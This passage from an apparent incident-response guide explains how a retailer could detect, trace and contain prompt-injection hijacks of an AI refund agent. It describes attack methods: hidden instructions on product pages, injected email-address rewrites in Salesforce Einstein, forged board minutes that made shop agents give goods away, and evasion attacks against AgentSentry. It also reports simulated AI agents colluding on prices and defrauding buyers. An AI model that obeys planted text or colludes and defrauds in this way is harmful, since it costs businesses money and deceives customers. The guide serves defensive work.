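A daily limit works badly against a small, steady change. Suppose a more careful attacker only doubles the affected line's generous refunds, from 4 a day to 8. The line would reach 14 on about 3% of days, so the alarm would take a month on average to go off.

A cumulative-sum chart adds up small excesses instead of judging each day alone. E. S. Page, a statistician, introduced the method in 1954 for continuous inspection in industry. Each day's score is the previous score plus the day's count minus an allowance, and it never falls below zero:

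S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + count − allowance)

The allowance normally lies between the ordinary count and the count the team wants to detect. With an allowance of 6, an ordinary day at 4 lowers the score by 2, and a hijacked day at 8 raises it by 2. Suppose the counts over six days are 8, 5, 11, 7, 9 and 8. The score is then 2, 1, 6, 7, 10 and 12. With an alarm limit of 11, the alarm goes off on the sixth day, although no single count reached 14.

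Six days is also about the average time to detect a hijack of this size. The hijack would cost about $1,440 in extra refunds before the alarm, compared with nearly $7,000 under the daily limit. With these settings, 100 such charts would together produce less than one false alarm per 100 days. A retailer could run both methods, since the daily limit catches a large hijack within hours.

### When the affected group is unknown

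Both methods require someone to choose the subsets beforehand, but a hijack might affect a group that nobody thought to chart, such as seven product lines whose pages quote the same supplier's leaflet. Checking every combination looks impossible, because 100 product lines can form about 10³⁰ groups.

Subset scanning makes the search manageable. Daniel Neill's work on fast subset scans (2012) uses a score for how far a group's count exceeds what its baseline predicts. For many such scores, an analyst can rank the lines by how unusual each one is and test only the top line, the top two, the top three and so on. The highest-scoring group is always among these, so 100 lines require 100 tests.

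One common score for Poisson counts is C × ln(C/B) + B − C, where C is the observed count and B the expected one. On a hijacked day, the whole company scores 1.6 (436 observed, 400 expected), while the affected line alone scores 56. Even on a normal day, though, the best group of lines the search finds would score around 20 by chance. The team has to estimate that figure by running the same search on simulated normal days, and only a score well above it is worth investigating.

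McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013) extended the idea to records with many attributes. Their method learns from normal data how the attributes usually go together, then estimates how improbable each value in a new record is. It looks for a group of records and attributes with too many improbable values. For the retailer, it might find that the odd refunds share a product page, a courier and a payment method. That would give investigators a place to start, though a shared courier could also mean the courier is losing parcels. The method is best run alongside charts of the known carriers, which are easier to interpret and to explain to the staff who must act on them.

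### What happened when people talked agents into bad deals

The retailer's hijack is easy to calculate with because it produces a steady excess of one kind of refund. Experiments with shopping and shopkeeping agents show that bad deals can take other forms.

Some hijacks would be easy to see in a chart of payments, because the payments would suddenly concentrate on one payee. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with agents acting for both sides. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, including false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors and two kinds of prompt injection, one of them posing as an emergency warning. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the injections often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5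 was virtually unaffected by the manipulation.

The same experiments also showed an innocent cause of a similar pattern. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. The researchers estimated that an offer was 10 to 30 times as likely to be chosen if it arrived first than if it arrived later, the largest effect they measured. A supplier that installs a faster system could therefore suddenly win most of an agent's orders without attacking anything. A team that sees this pattern should compare prices and response times before assuming a hijack.

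The prices an agent pays can also show an influence that isn't visible from its choices alone. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models pairs of matched headphones or coffee machines and added a selling phrase, such as a claim to be the best seller, to one product in each pair. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the phrases or framings each led models to choose the promoted product at least 95% of the time, so they looked equally strong. But the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A retailer that monitors a purchasing agent should therefore record how much the agent overpaid compared with the best matching offer, as well as which supplier it chose. Ordinary advertising can also cause overpayment, so the baseline should include some.

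In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real store in an office, with control over stock, prices and messages to customers. Employees talked the agent into giving them many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. It also priced metal cubes below cost without doing any research. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days. Simple rules would have caught much of this. For example, a system that knows what each item cost can flag a sale below cost without a statistical test.

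The second phase shows why the retailer should track all kinds of concession together. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company moved the shop to newer models and added a second agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue. Someone tracking only discounts would have seen a large improvement and missed the losses from refunds and credits. The supervising agent approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic concluded that it had many of the same blind spots. Having one agent approve another's refunds is therefore a poor substitute for checking the totals.

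Journalists at the Wall Street Journal then attacked the shop from outside Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the agent began with $1,000 and could make single purchases of up to $80, a limit that did not protect its selling prices. The newspaper's account, carried by To Vima, says that one reporter cited a fake company rule and got the agent to cut every price to zero. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red. After an upgrade that included the supervising agent, another reporter presented forged board minutes suspending all profit-making. Both agents accepted the minutes and everything became free again.

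These losses were obvious because the customers were trying to cause them and talked about it openly. In ordinary trade, people may not notice a bad deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly gave some people a weaker model. The weaker model sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and the stronger one sold it to the same buyer for $65. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale. The retailer therefore can't rely on complaints, even from people who lose money. The parallel runs exposed the gap because the same goods sold under different conditions. A retailer could make a similar comparison by having a separate agent decide a sample of refund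 requests using only the order and the policy, then checking its decisions against the original agent's.

Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Agents can also distort a market without any manipulation by customers. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that the newer models Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began to coordinate their prices by email during a simulated year of competition. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. If competing agents coordinate prices, the market price is no longer an independent standard for judging any one of them.

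### Where the method fails

An attacker can stay under the limits. One extra generous refund a day in one product line costs the retailer $60 a day, or nearly $22,000 a year, and the cumulative-sum chart described above would probably take many months to catch it. The attacker can't easily steal more by spreading the theft across lines, because one extra refund a day in each of 100 lines raises the company's daily total from 400 to 500, which is five standard deviations above normal. The retailer therefore needs the company total to detect theft spread across many lines, as well as the single-line charts to detect theft concentrated in one. It also needs a chart of the money refunded, because a count misses an attacker who makes the usual number of generous refunds much larger.

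Legitimate changes can look like an attack. If the retailer extends the return period for one product line, its agent may start approving 40 returns a day that the old policy would have refused. Pressure to sell has a similar effect. When Wang, Shi and colleagues gave trading agents deadlines and targets, the number of agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model made more attempts to promise one item to several buyers. The retailer can avoid many false alarms by keeping a register of promotions and policy changes and adjusting the baseline when one begins. The register must be separate from the pages the agent reads. If monitoring software accepted a product page as evidence of a promotion, an attacker could make unusual refunds look legitimate by adding a false promotion to the page.

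The baseline may include the attack. If the retailer judges each day against the average of the previous 28, the affected line's baseline rises from 4 to 22 after two weeks of the hijack and to 40 after four weeks, so the hijack looks normal. An attacker who starts slowly may never set off an alarm. A fixed baseline from a period that the retailer has checked by hand avoids this drift, but it becomes outdated as the business changes. Comparison with similar product lines helps, since a line with 20% generous refunds still stands out when the others have 2%, but it fails if the hijack reached all of them before monitoring began. Policy is the most dependable standard here because past behaviour doesn't change it.

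Losses that don't appear in a price are the hardest to notice. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examined services whose quality buyers can't easily judge, such as many repairs. The AI buyers seemed to decide mostly on price, and AI sellers got away with widespread fraud. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that agents exploited weaknesses in a reputation system without being told to, mainly in timing, where detection was weakest. Both results come from simulations, but they suggest that a team that tracks only prices will miss late deliveries, poor workmanship and false descriptions.

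Some hijacks involve no transaction. At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, the security firm Zenity demonstrated an attack on Salesforce Einstein, an assistant that works with a company's customer records. The attacker first used a form on the victim's website to plant specially written records. These had no effect until a sales representative asked the assistant a routine question about recent cases. The assistant then read the planted text, followed it as if it were legitimate instructions, and replaced every customer's email address with one at a domain the attacker controlled. The Decoder explains that the new addresses encoded the old ones, so the attacker could tell where each message was meant to go. Salesforce confirmed that it had fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025.

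No refund, discount or payment would have looked wrong after such an attack. If the attacker passed each message on to its real recipient, customers might not have noticed either. However, a company can count how many addresses changed and how many of those share a domain. If staff normally correct 20 addresses a day, thousands of changes to a single new domain would stand out. But an attacker who changed only the largest customer's address would hardly affect that count. If the attacker had the assistant copy the addresses without changing the records, the company could detect the theft only from a record of what the assistant read and sent.

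## How does a team confirm a hijack and find every affected operation?

An alarm on the refund agent's results gives the retailer a product line, a rough date and the number of generous refunds, here 40 in a day when 4 would be normal. It does not identify the cause, which determines where the team should look next. If a poisoned page caused the refunds, the team needs a list of everything that read it, but that list is useless if a gang of dishonest customers caused them.

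### Five explanations for the same 40 refunds

| Explanation | What the records would probably show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | A common error, such as the same wrong date or amount, that begins with a release | Compare the start with the release log and work through a few refunds by hand |
| Policy change | Refunds that break the old policy but satisfy a new one | Ask the head of refunds and read the register of policy changes |
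| Customer fraud | The same customers, cards, addresses or stories, and false claims about the goods | Compare the claims with warehouse and courier records |
| Model update | More generous refunds in many product lines from the day of the change | Split the results by model version |
| Hijack | Unrelated customers whose requests share a page, tool or memory entry | Read the exact text the agent received, then rerun requests without the suspect part |

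Timing quickly narrows the possible explanations. The affected line normally produces a generous refund about every six hours, but during the hijack it produces one every 36 minutes. The team can usually date the start to within a few hours, then look for a release, policy, model or page that changed around that time. A busy retailer changes something most days, though, so a change that coincides with the start may not be the cause.

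The affected line also still receives 200 requests a day, which suggests that this isn't organised fraud. If customers had discovered that the agent was giving money away, more of them would probably be asking for refunds.

Two explanations can be true at once. For example, a hijack may work on only one model version, or fraudsters may notice the generous refunds and join in, so that the same customers appear repeatedly even though the problem began with a web page. Finding hidden text doesn't confirm a hijack, because ordinary web pages contain hidden text for search engines and screen readers, and even a real injection may have had no effect.

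CoSAI advises teams to confirm that they have a security incident, estimate which users and data it affects, and then prioritize it by impact. Confirming a hijack can take the longest of these steps, so the retailer may have to limit refunds before it is sure.

### The records an investigator needs

CoSAI lists twelve attributes to log for each interaction with an AI system. For the refund agent, most of the investigation depends on eight of them:

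- the time of each step
- the identity of the user or machine that acted
- the prompt, meaning the text sent to the model
- the output, meaning the text the model produced
- the model's name and version
- the retrieved documents, such as the product page
- the tool calls, such as the refund itself
- a trace or session identifier that links all of these for one run

The other four are the amount of text processed, the response time, the model's confidence and drift in its inputs or outputs. They are better suited to catching someone who overloads or copies a model. A refund agent that follows instructions in hidden text may have normal readings on all four.

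The list has no field for the business outcome. The agent's log might show that it called the refund tool for an order, but other systems record how much policy allowed, how much was paid and whether the goods were returned. The retailer has to join those records with the agent's log to find out which page the agent had read before each generous refund.

A team can match payments to agent traces most reliably if the refund tool's software, not the agent, writes the trace identifier into each payment record. Without a shared identifier, the team must match order numbers and times, which causes errors when one order has two refunds or the tool retries a failed payment.

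The retailer should keep the text of each document exactly as the agent received it, or keep one copy of every version and record which version each run used. If the log contains only the document's address, an attacker who can edit the page can restore it after a few days, and the address will then lead to a harmless page.

A scenario Microsoft published in March 2026 shows why the exact input matters. A finance analyst receives an email with a link to an article on a trusted news site and asks an AI tool to summarise it. An attacker has ended the link with a # sign and an instruction to present the article as highly negative. The tool copies the whole link into its prompt, so the model reads the instruction along with the article.

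Browsers don't send the part of a link after the # to the website, so an instruction hidden there never reaches the news site. The article is genuine, and the site's own logs would look normal. CoSAI sensibly recommends collecting web server and database logs, but here the instruction is recorded only in the email and in the tool's prompt.

Microsoft's playbook has five steps: find out which AI tools staff use, monitor their prompts, restrict what they can reach, investigate, and keep watching. In the fourth step, the investigator matches the tool's activity with the outside links it received and the files it accessed. In the analyst's case, the investigator would find the link, the prompt and the slanted summary, then check whether the tool opened any sensitive files. A careful investigator would also search the company's mail for everyone else who received the link.

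The case is an illustration built around Microsoft's own products, and the tool in it only writes a summary. There is no odd payment to investigate, so somebody has to notice that the summary is unfair. The company also hadn't approved the tool and may not have access to its prompts, which is a good reason to begin with an inventory of tools.

### Comparing a run with the agent's normal behaviour

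Once the records exist, software can help sort through them. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns how an agent normally uses its tools and flags departures from that pattern. It needs only the log of a gateway, software that sits between the agent and its tools and records every call and reply.

TraceAegis analyses normal runs to find which tools come before others. It splits each run into short units, such as recording a symptom and then choosing a hospital department. A language model then writes the conditions for each unit, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis checks whether its units have appeared before and, if they have, whether their conditions hold. It flags the run if either check fails.

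Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a clinic's triage agent and a car manufacturer's purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs used an unfamiliar sequence of tools. The rest followed a familiar sequence but made no sense, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs. It caught all 150 abnormal purchasing runs with unfamiliar sequences but missed 20 of the 150 with familiar ones. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, it missed 86 of the 150 with familiar sequences. Separately, at a technology company, it found 132 of 140 anomalies that an internal team had planted in the sequences of tool calls.

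The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, but its other figures imply one. The reported accuracy fits a test with 300 normal runs in each scenario. If so, about 10 normal clinic runs (3.3%) and 21 normal purchasing runs (7%) set off an alarm with DeepSeek-V3.

A later test by other researchers was much less favourable. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested TraceAegis on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated travel, office, banking and messaging tasks, and found that TraceAegis interfered with 34% to 36% of the harmless ones. The researchers were comparing it with their own system, so they had a stake in the result. But a likely reason for the worse result is that AgentDojo's tasks vary widely, while the clinic and purchasing agents follow fixed routines that are easier to learn.

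The retailer's agent also follows a fixed routine, so its false alarm rate may be closer to the lower figure. Even so, 3.3% of 20,000 requests is 660 false alarms a day, compared with 36 refunds that the hijack caused. The method is better suited to examining a product line where an alarm has already occurred.

TraceAegis's sequence check can't detect a hijacked refund run, because the run uses the same tools in the same order as a normal one. Its check on conditions might flag a refund for a very late return, but it would also flag the 4 ordinary generous refunds, and the retailer can already find all 40 by comparing payments with policy. TraceAegis would be more useful if the hidden text also made the agent do something new, such as emailing a stranger or changing a customer's address.

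### Testing whether the text caused the refund

To learn whether the page caused the generous refunds, the team can rerun decisions without the suspect text and see whether the refunds disappear. AgentSentry does this automatically while an agent is working. Each time a tool returns outside content, the system saves the agent's state and works out the next action under up to four conditions, with the tools disconnected so that nothing actually happens:

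1. The user's request and the outside content stay as they are.
2. An audit question replaces the user's request. It asks whether the content is trying to direct the agent and, if so, for the exact words and the action they call for.
3. The user's request returns, but AgentSentry deletes the words quoted in the audit.
4. The audit question runs again on the content without those words.

If the agent plans an action under condition 1 but drops it under condition 3, the action depended on the deleted words. AgentSentry also checks that the action named in the audit disappears under condition 4. Two more rules cover influence that builds up over three successive tool results and injected actions that the agent carries out only later. When AgentSentry finds a takeover, it removes the injected text and lets the agent continue with the user's task.

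Zhang and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. Without a defence, between 26% and 39% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model. With AgentSentry, no attacks succeeded, though zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.39%. AgentSentry wrongly intervened in 2 to 5 of the 97 harmless tasks. All three models are old, so the success rates without a defence are weak evidence about current agents.

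The reruns take time and money. On harmless tasks, the average time rose from 17 to 38 seconds and the amount of text processed grew two and a half times, by about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) per task. If refund requests are similar in size, checking all 20,000 would add about 140 million tokens a day, while checking only the affected line would add 1.4 million.

AgentSentry did worse when the attack unfolded over many steps. In workflows of up to 24 stages, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry interfered with 9 of 96 harmless controls. Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks to get past it. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, 2 also succeeded against AgentSentry, both by supplying a false recipient as if it were ordinary data.

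Both matter a great deal for the retailer. The audit question is meant to find instructions, such as text on a page telling the agent to ignore the refund policy. AgentSentry would probably leave in place a false fact with no instruction, such as a 365-day return period for the product. An honest employee could make the same mistake, so the team would need the page's editing history to tell an attack from an error.

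A simpler comparison covers both possibilities. The team takes one day's 200 requests from the affected line and reruns them twice with the refund tool disconnected, first with the page as the agent received it and then with an older version known to be clean. If the page is responsible, the first run should produce about 40 generous refunds and the second about 4. This works even if nobody recognises an instruction in the page, but the retailer must have kept the old page and the full inputs.

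Rerunning only a few requests can make a poisoned page look harmless. Each request has only a 20% chance of a generous refund, so if the team reruns ten of them on the poisoned page, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that every decision stays within policy. With 21 requests, that chance falls below 1%. The team should also vary the requests, since some kinds may be far easier to influence than others.

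Even a full rerun establishes the cause only for the refunds as a group, because any one refund may disappear from a single clean rerun by chance.

### Tracing a payment back to the text

The comparison above works once the team suspects a particular page. When it has only a bad payment and months of logs, it needs a way to find the page. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, published a method for this in October. It starts from one suspicious tool call and works backwards:

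1. It finds the user request that came before the suspicious call and sets aside the rest of the log.
2. It uses the agent's written reasoning to link each tool call to the material that prompted it, such as a page or an email.
3. It works out what the user's request allowed, including steps that the user didn't spell out. Permission to send a report, for example, includes permission to find and read it.
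4. It checks each tool call for an action, a target or a condition outside those limits.
5. It follows the chain of out-of-bounds calls back to its beginning.

If the chain begins with content from outside, AgentTracer attributes the bad call to an injection and reports where the text entered. If the chain begins anywhere else, it does not attribute the call to an injection, since the agent may have misunderstood. Investigators can use this rule to tell hijacks from ordinary mistakes, which are common enough to matter. In 100 runs with no attack, Yao and colleagues found that 25 of 394 steps departed from what the user asked. AgentTracer wrongly flagged another 13 steps, or 3.52% of the legitimate ones.

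AgentTracer's main test mixed 600 successful attacks into records of 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 normal tool calls, gathered over five months. AgentTracer found the exact line where the hostile text had entered in 94.17% of cases. It identified about 90% of the malicious tool calls, and about 94% of the calls it listed as malicious were malicious.

Yao and colleagues also gave two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenClaw, the raw logs from a smaller set of 100 attacks. Codex found the entry point in 70% of cases and OpenClaw in 69%, compared with 94% for AgentTracer, and both recovered less than half of the malicious calls. A team that just gives its logs to a capable agent and asks what happened should therefore expect an incomplete answer. METR's investigators had a similar problem when they used agents to read the Hugging Face transcripts.

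AgentTracer depends on the agent's written reasoning, which some commercial models don't reveal and which may not reflect how the model reached its decision. When Yao and colleagues linked the tool calls by order alone, the share of entry points found fell from 91% to 74%. Narrowing the log around the suspicious call mainly saves time and tokens. Without that step, the analysis took 31% longer and used 51% more tokens, with almost the same accuracy.

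The retailer would have to adapt the method by adding its refund policy to the limits in step 3. The customer asked for a refund, and the agent paid the right customer for the right order, so the action and the target both pass. Only the conditions are wrong, and those come from the policy, not from the customer's request.

Investigators who find the page that carried the injection may still not know who planted it, because a product page can combine the retailer's description, a supplier's leaflet and dozens of customer reviews. In *PromptLocate* (2025), Jia, Liu and colleagues consider a similar case, in which an attacker splits an injection across three consecutive product reviews so that an AI summary will complain of poor quality. Once investigators know which reviews contain the injection, they know which accounts posted it. Searching each review for the complete text would find nothing,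 because no single review contains all of it.

### Searching backwards, then forwards

Scoping is the search for every session, transaction, memory entry and system that the hijack affected. The team traces the bad refunds back to the content that caused them, then finds everything that read that content.

The team should start the backward search from several refunds. About 4 of the 40 would have happened anyway, so a single refund picked at random has a 10% chance of being unrelated to the hijack. With three, the chance that all are unrelated is about 0.1%.

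The team then lists what the agent read in each of those runs. Every run in the company includes the written refund policy, so the policy alone can't explain a rise in one product line. The product page is a better candidate, since only that line's requests use it. To test this, the team can compare requests that involved the page with requests in other lines. Comparing generous and normal refunds within the line won't help, because the agent read the page for all 200.

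The forward search covers much more than the 40 refunds:

| What to search for | Where to look | What the retailer finds or should check |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund run that read the page | Retrieved documents | 200 runs a day, including 160 that stayed within policy |
| Generous refunds in those runs | Trace identifiers joined to payments | 40 a day, about 36 of them due to the text |
| Anything else those runs did | Tool calls | Emails, address changes and notes saved to memory |
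| Later runs that read those notes | Memory reads | Possibly every run, if the agent always loads the same notes |
| Other agents that read the page | Retrieved documents for every agent | The purchasing agent's orders |
| Other pages with similar text or the same editor | Page histories and accounts | More product lines |

The search should include the 160 runs with normal refunds because the agent read the hostile text in those runs too. It may have paid the correct amount and still sent a customer's details to someone or saved a false note. The search period starts when the page was edited, rather than at the first alarm. If the text had been there for three days, the team would have 600 runs to examine, including 120 with generous refunds, about 12 of which would have happened without the hostile text.

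Memory can greatly enlarge the search. If one run saved a note that customers needn't return goods, and the agent loads its notes before every decision, the number of exposed requests would jump from 200 a day to 20,000. CoSAI's twelve attributes don't include a separate one for memory, so the retailer should log each read or write of a note as a tool call. Yao and colleagues suggest tracing such a note back to the session that created it and continuing the trace there. In 45 cases of this kind, AgentTracer found the entry point more than 85% of the time, though Yao and colleagues consider the sample too small to generalize from.

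Each time the team finds another page, note, tool or agent involved in the hijack, it has to search again from there. For example, if the purchasing agent read the page and wrote a summary for a third agent, the team has to examine everything that read the summary. The team can stop when a full round of searching finds nothing new.

Searching all the logs for the page, the editor and the text is a more reliable way to check the rest of the business than sampling, provided that the logs are complete. If the team inspects 300 random requests from outside the affected line and finds no sign of the hijack, up to 1% of the requests there could still be affected (at 95% confidence). That would be nearly 200 of the other 19,800 requests a day, as many as in the affected line itself. The steady 2% rate in other product lines is reassuring, but a leak of customer data wouldn't show up in it.

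### Keeping evidence that others can check

CoSAI warns that a model will not generally produce the same output twice, even from the same input and instructions. Rerunning a request can show how often a page leads to generous refunds, but it can't recover what the agent originally wrote. So the retailer has to keep the original outputs, along with the developer's instructions, the customer's request, the model's settings and the replies from each tool. It should record a digital fingerprint of each file and note who has handled it, so that an auditor or a court can see that nobody has changed the files.

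Privacy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than storage. If a full trace takes up 100 kilobytes, the refund agent produces only about 2 gigabytes a day. But refund requests contain names, addresses and sometimes very personal reasons for returning something. CoSAI calls for privacy controls on logged prompts and suggests setting retention periods when designing the system. The retailer could keep routine traces for a limited time, restrict access to a few people, and copy the relevant traces to a separate case file when an investigation begins. The time limit should be longer than a slow hijack might go unnoticed. With 30 days of logs, for example, the team could not trace a page edited 39 days ago.

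CoSAI also recommends recording which user inputs go into training data. If the retailer trains its next refund model on past decisions, each day of the hijack adds 40 generous refunds to the examples. The new model may then learn the attacker's policy even if the page is never in its input. The team should mark these records so nobody reuses them as examples of good decisions.

The logs also contain the attacker's text, which could manipulate any language model that reads them. For example, the attacker could add a line to the product page instructing AI systems to classify refunds for this item as legitimate, and a model that helps with the investigation might follow it. Yao and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter the logs, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because an accurate log includes the hostile text word for word.

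CoSAI advises running AI analysis tools in isolated environments. The retailer can go further by giving the model no tools or network access and accepting only answers from a fixed list, such as "within policy", "generous" or "unclear". Ordinary software should count the refunds. If the payment records contain 40 generous refunds and the model identifies only 12, someone needs to read the other 28. The team can also include a few past refunds that staff have already judged by hand, with the suspect page text attached, and check whether the model still classifies them correctly.

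## What should be switched off, and in what order?

When the retailer's team begins to suspect the product page, the hijack is costing about $90 an hour, or $2,160 a day. A full search of the logs may take days, so the team has to act before it knows how far the hijack reaches. Containment means stopping further harm before anyone has removed the cause. It can be as narrow as blocking one page or as wide as shutting down every agent in the company. Narrower steps disrupt less, but they are more likely to fail if the team is wrong about the cause.

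### The choices, from narrowest to widest

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the content source | New runs that would read the poisoned page | Copies of the text, saved notes and runs already under way | Decisions that need the page |
| Quarantine sessions | Conversations and tasks that have already read the text | New sessions that read it | The open requests in those sessions |
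| Cap or remove one tool | Payments above the cap, or all use of the tool | The agent's other tools | Large refunds wait, or all refunds do |
| Require approval | Listed actions that a person refuses | Unlisted actions, and bad ones that a person approves | Fast decisions |
| Send the affected line to people | The agent's decisions in that line | The agent in every other line | Fast refunds for 200 requests a day |
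| Revoke credentials | The agent's access to other systems, and any stolen copies of its credentials | Tokens that services still accept, and jobs that other systems hold | Everything else that uses the same credentials |
| Stop the agent | All its new decisions | Queued payments, other agents and stolen credentials | Fast refunds for 20,000 requests a day |
| Stop every agent that shares its memory or tools | Spread through shared notes and tools | Queued payments and stolen credentials | Several business processes at once |

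For a suspected prompt injection, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises blocking the malicious document, address or email so that the system can't retrieve it again. This takes little effort, but agents often read a stored copy of a page, so the team must block the copies too. The team should also give the agent the last clean version of the blocked content, because an agent that can't find information it needs, such as return terms, may guess it.

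Quarantining sessions would do little for the retailer, because each refund request starts a short new run that reads the page again. Quarantining is more useful when an attacker manipulates an agent in a long chat, or when one task runs for hours.

Removing a single tool may only shift the losses to another. In Project Vend, refunds and store credits rose while discounts fell. If the hidden text is a general instruction to be generous and the retailer removes the refund tool, the agent may hand out store credit instead. Any limit should therefore cover every tool the agent can use to give away money.

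CoSAI sorts containment steps by the type of system. For a plain language model, it recommends checking inputs, filtering content and lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is. For a model with memory, it adds resetting the memory and isolating sessions. For a system that retrieves documents, it recommends quarantining the source and validating what comes back. For an agent, it recommends disabling tools and tightening permissions. The retailer's agent both retrieves documents and uses tools, and CoSAI recommends combining the strategies for that type.

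The classification is a useful checklist, but it doesn't show which step to take first. Lowering the temperature is also a doubtful remedy for a hijack. It makes a model's output more consistent, so requests on which the hidden text usually succeeds could go wrong every time.

### The cost of a partial or full stop

Suppose it costs $4 to have a person decide a refund request. Stopping the agent entirely would then cost 20,000 × $4 = $80,000 a day, while stopping it only for the affected line would cost $800. The smaller stop would prevent $2,160 a day in bad refunds, which is more than it costs.

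A full stop makes financial sense only if the hijack may have spread. If it changed 18% of decisions everywhere, as it does in the affected line, it would add 3,600 generous refunds a day and cost $216,000. Of that, $213,840 would come from the other 19,800 requests. With p as the chance that the hijack has spread this far, the expected daily costs are:

- stopping only the affected line = $800 + p × $213,840
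- stopping the whole agent = $80,000

The two are equal when p = $79,200 / $213,840, or about 37%. Above that, the full stop is cheaper.

The retailer can apply the same threshold to each product line. A hijacked request loses 18% × $60 = $10.80 on average, while having a person decide it costs $4. Handing a line to people therefore saves money when the chance that the line is hijacked exceeds $4 / $10.80, which is again 37%. A line whose page was edited from the same account on the same day might well exceed that threshold, but most other lines would not.

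Outcome monitoring can quickly rule out the worst case. A hijack that had already spread everywhere would produce about 167 generous refunds an hour, compared with 17 an hour on a normal day. The retailer counts 436 a day, or about 18 an hour, so refund decisions can't have changed on that scale yet. The hijack could still spread later, perhaps through a saved note, or it could be doing harm that doesn't appear in refunds.

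Such harm can greatly lower the threshold for a full stop. If the agent could also send customers' details to an outsider, a hijack that had spread everywhere might cause $800,000 of total damage a day. A full stop would then be worth its cost at a 10% chance of spread.

The $4 figure also holds only if the retailer has enough trained staff. If one person can decide 100 requests a day, replacing the agent takes two people on the affected line and 200 in a full stop. A company that handed refund decisions to an agent years ago probably doesn't have 200 people to spare, so most customers would have to wait during a full stop.

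### A cap that the refund tool enforces

If the refund tool can check payments against policy, the retailer has a better option than either kind of stop. The agent keeps deciding all 20,000 requests, while the tool pays refunds that are within policy and holds more generous ones for a person to review.

On a hijacked day, people would review 436 refunds at a cost of $1,744. If the hijack spread everywhere, they would review 4,000 for $16,000. Assuming that reviewers reject the refunds the hijack caused and approve the rest, the options compare as follows:

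| Measure | Daily cost if the hijack stays in one line | Daily cost if it has spread everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| No action | $2,160 | $216,000 |
| Stop the affected line | $800 | $214,640 |
| Cap with review in every line | $1,744 | $16,000 |
| Stop the agent | $80,000 | $80,000 |

The company-wide cap costs $944 a day more than stopping the affected line if the hijack hasn't spread, but saves nearly $200,000 a day if it has. The cap is the better choice if the chance of spread exceeds about 0.5%, and few teams could justify a lower estimate early in an investigation.

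The limit has to be in the tool's software, because an injection can override a limit written into the agent's instructions. The tool should use the order and warehouse records to calculate what each customer is owed, and reviewers should rely on those records instead of the agent's stated reasons.

Even with the cap, the agent could refuse refunds that customers deserve, or send a correct amount to the wrong card. It could also split a large refund into several small ones, unless the tool adds up all payments on the same order. The cap doesn't cover emails, address changes or notes saved to memory, so the retailer needs separate limits on those.

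### Knight Capital: a fault on one of eight servers

Knight Capital's trading failure in 2012, before AI agents, shows what can happen when a company's limits don't stop anything and its staff must find a fault while the system is still running. On 1 August, the US stockbroker lost more than $460 million after a fault in the system that sent its orders to the market, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Knight settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

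The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a technician installed new software on seven of the system's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so orders with that setting activated the old code on the eighth server. That code could no longer detect when it had filled an order, and it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

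Staff tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also held the old code, which incoming orders then activated, so the fault spread from one server to the others.

The retailer could make a similar mistake by going back to an earlier version of its model, which is one of CoSAI's containment steps. That would help if a faulty update caused the generous refunds. But if hidden text caused them, the older model may be easier to hijack, as Claude Opus 4.8 was in Anthropic's tests. The retailer should try any such change on a few requests first, with the payments held.

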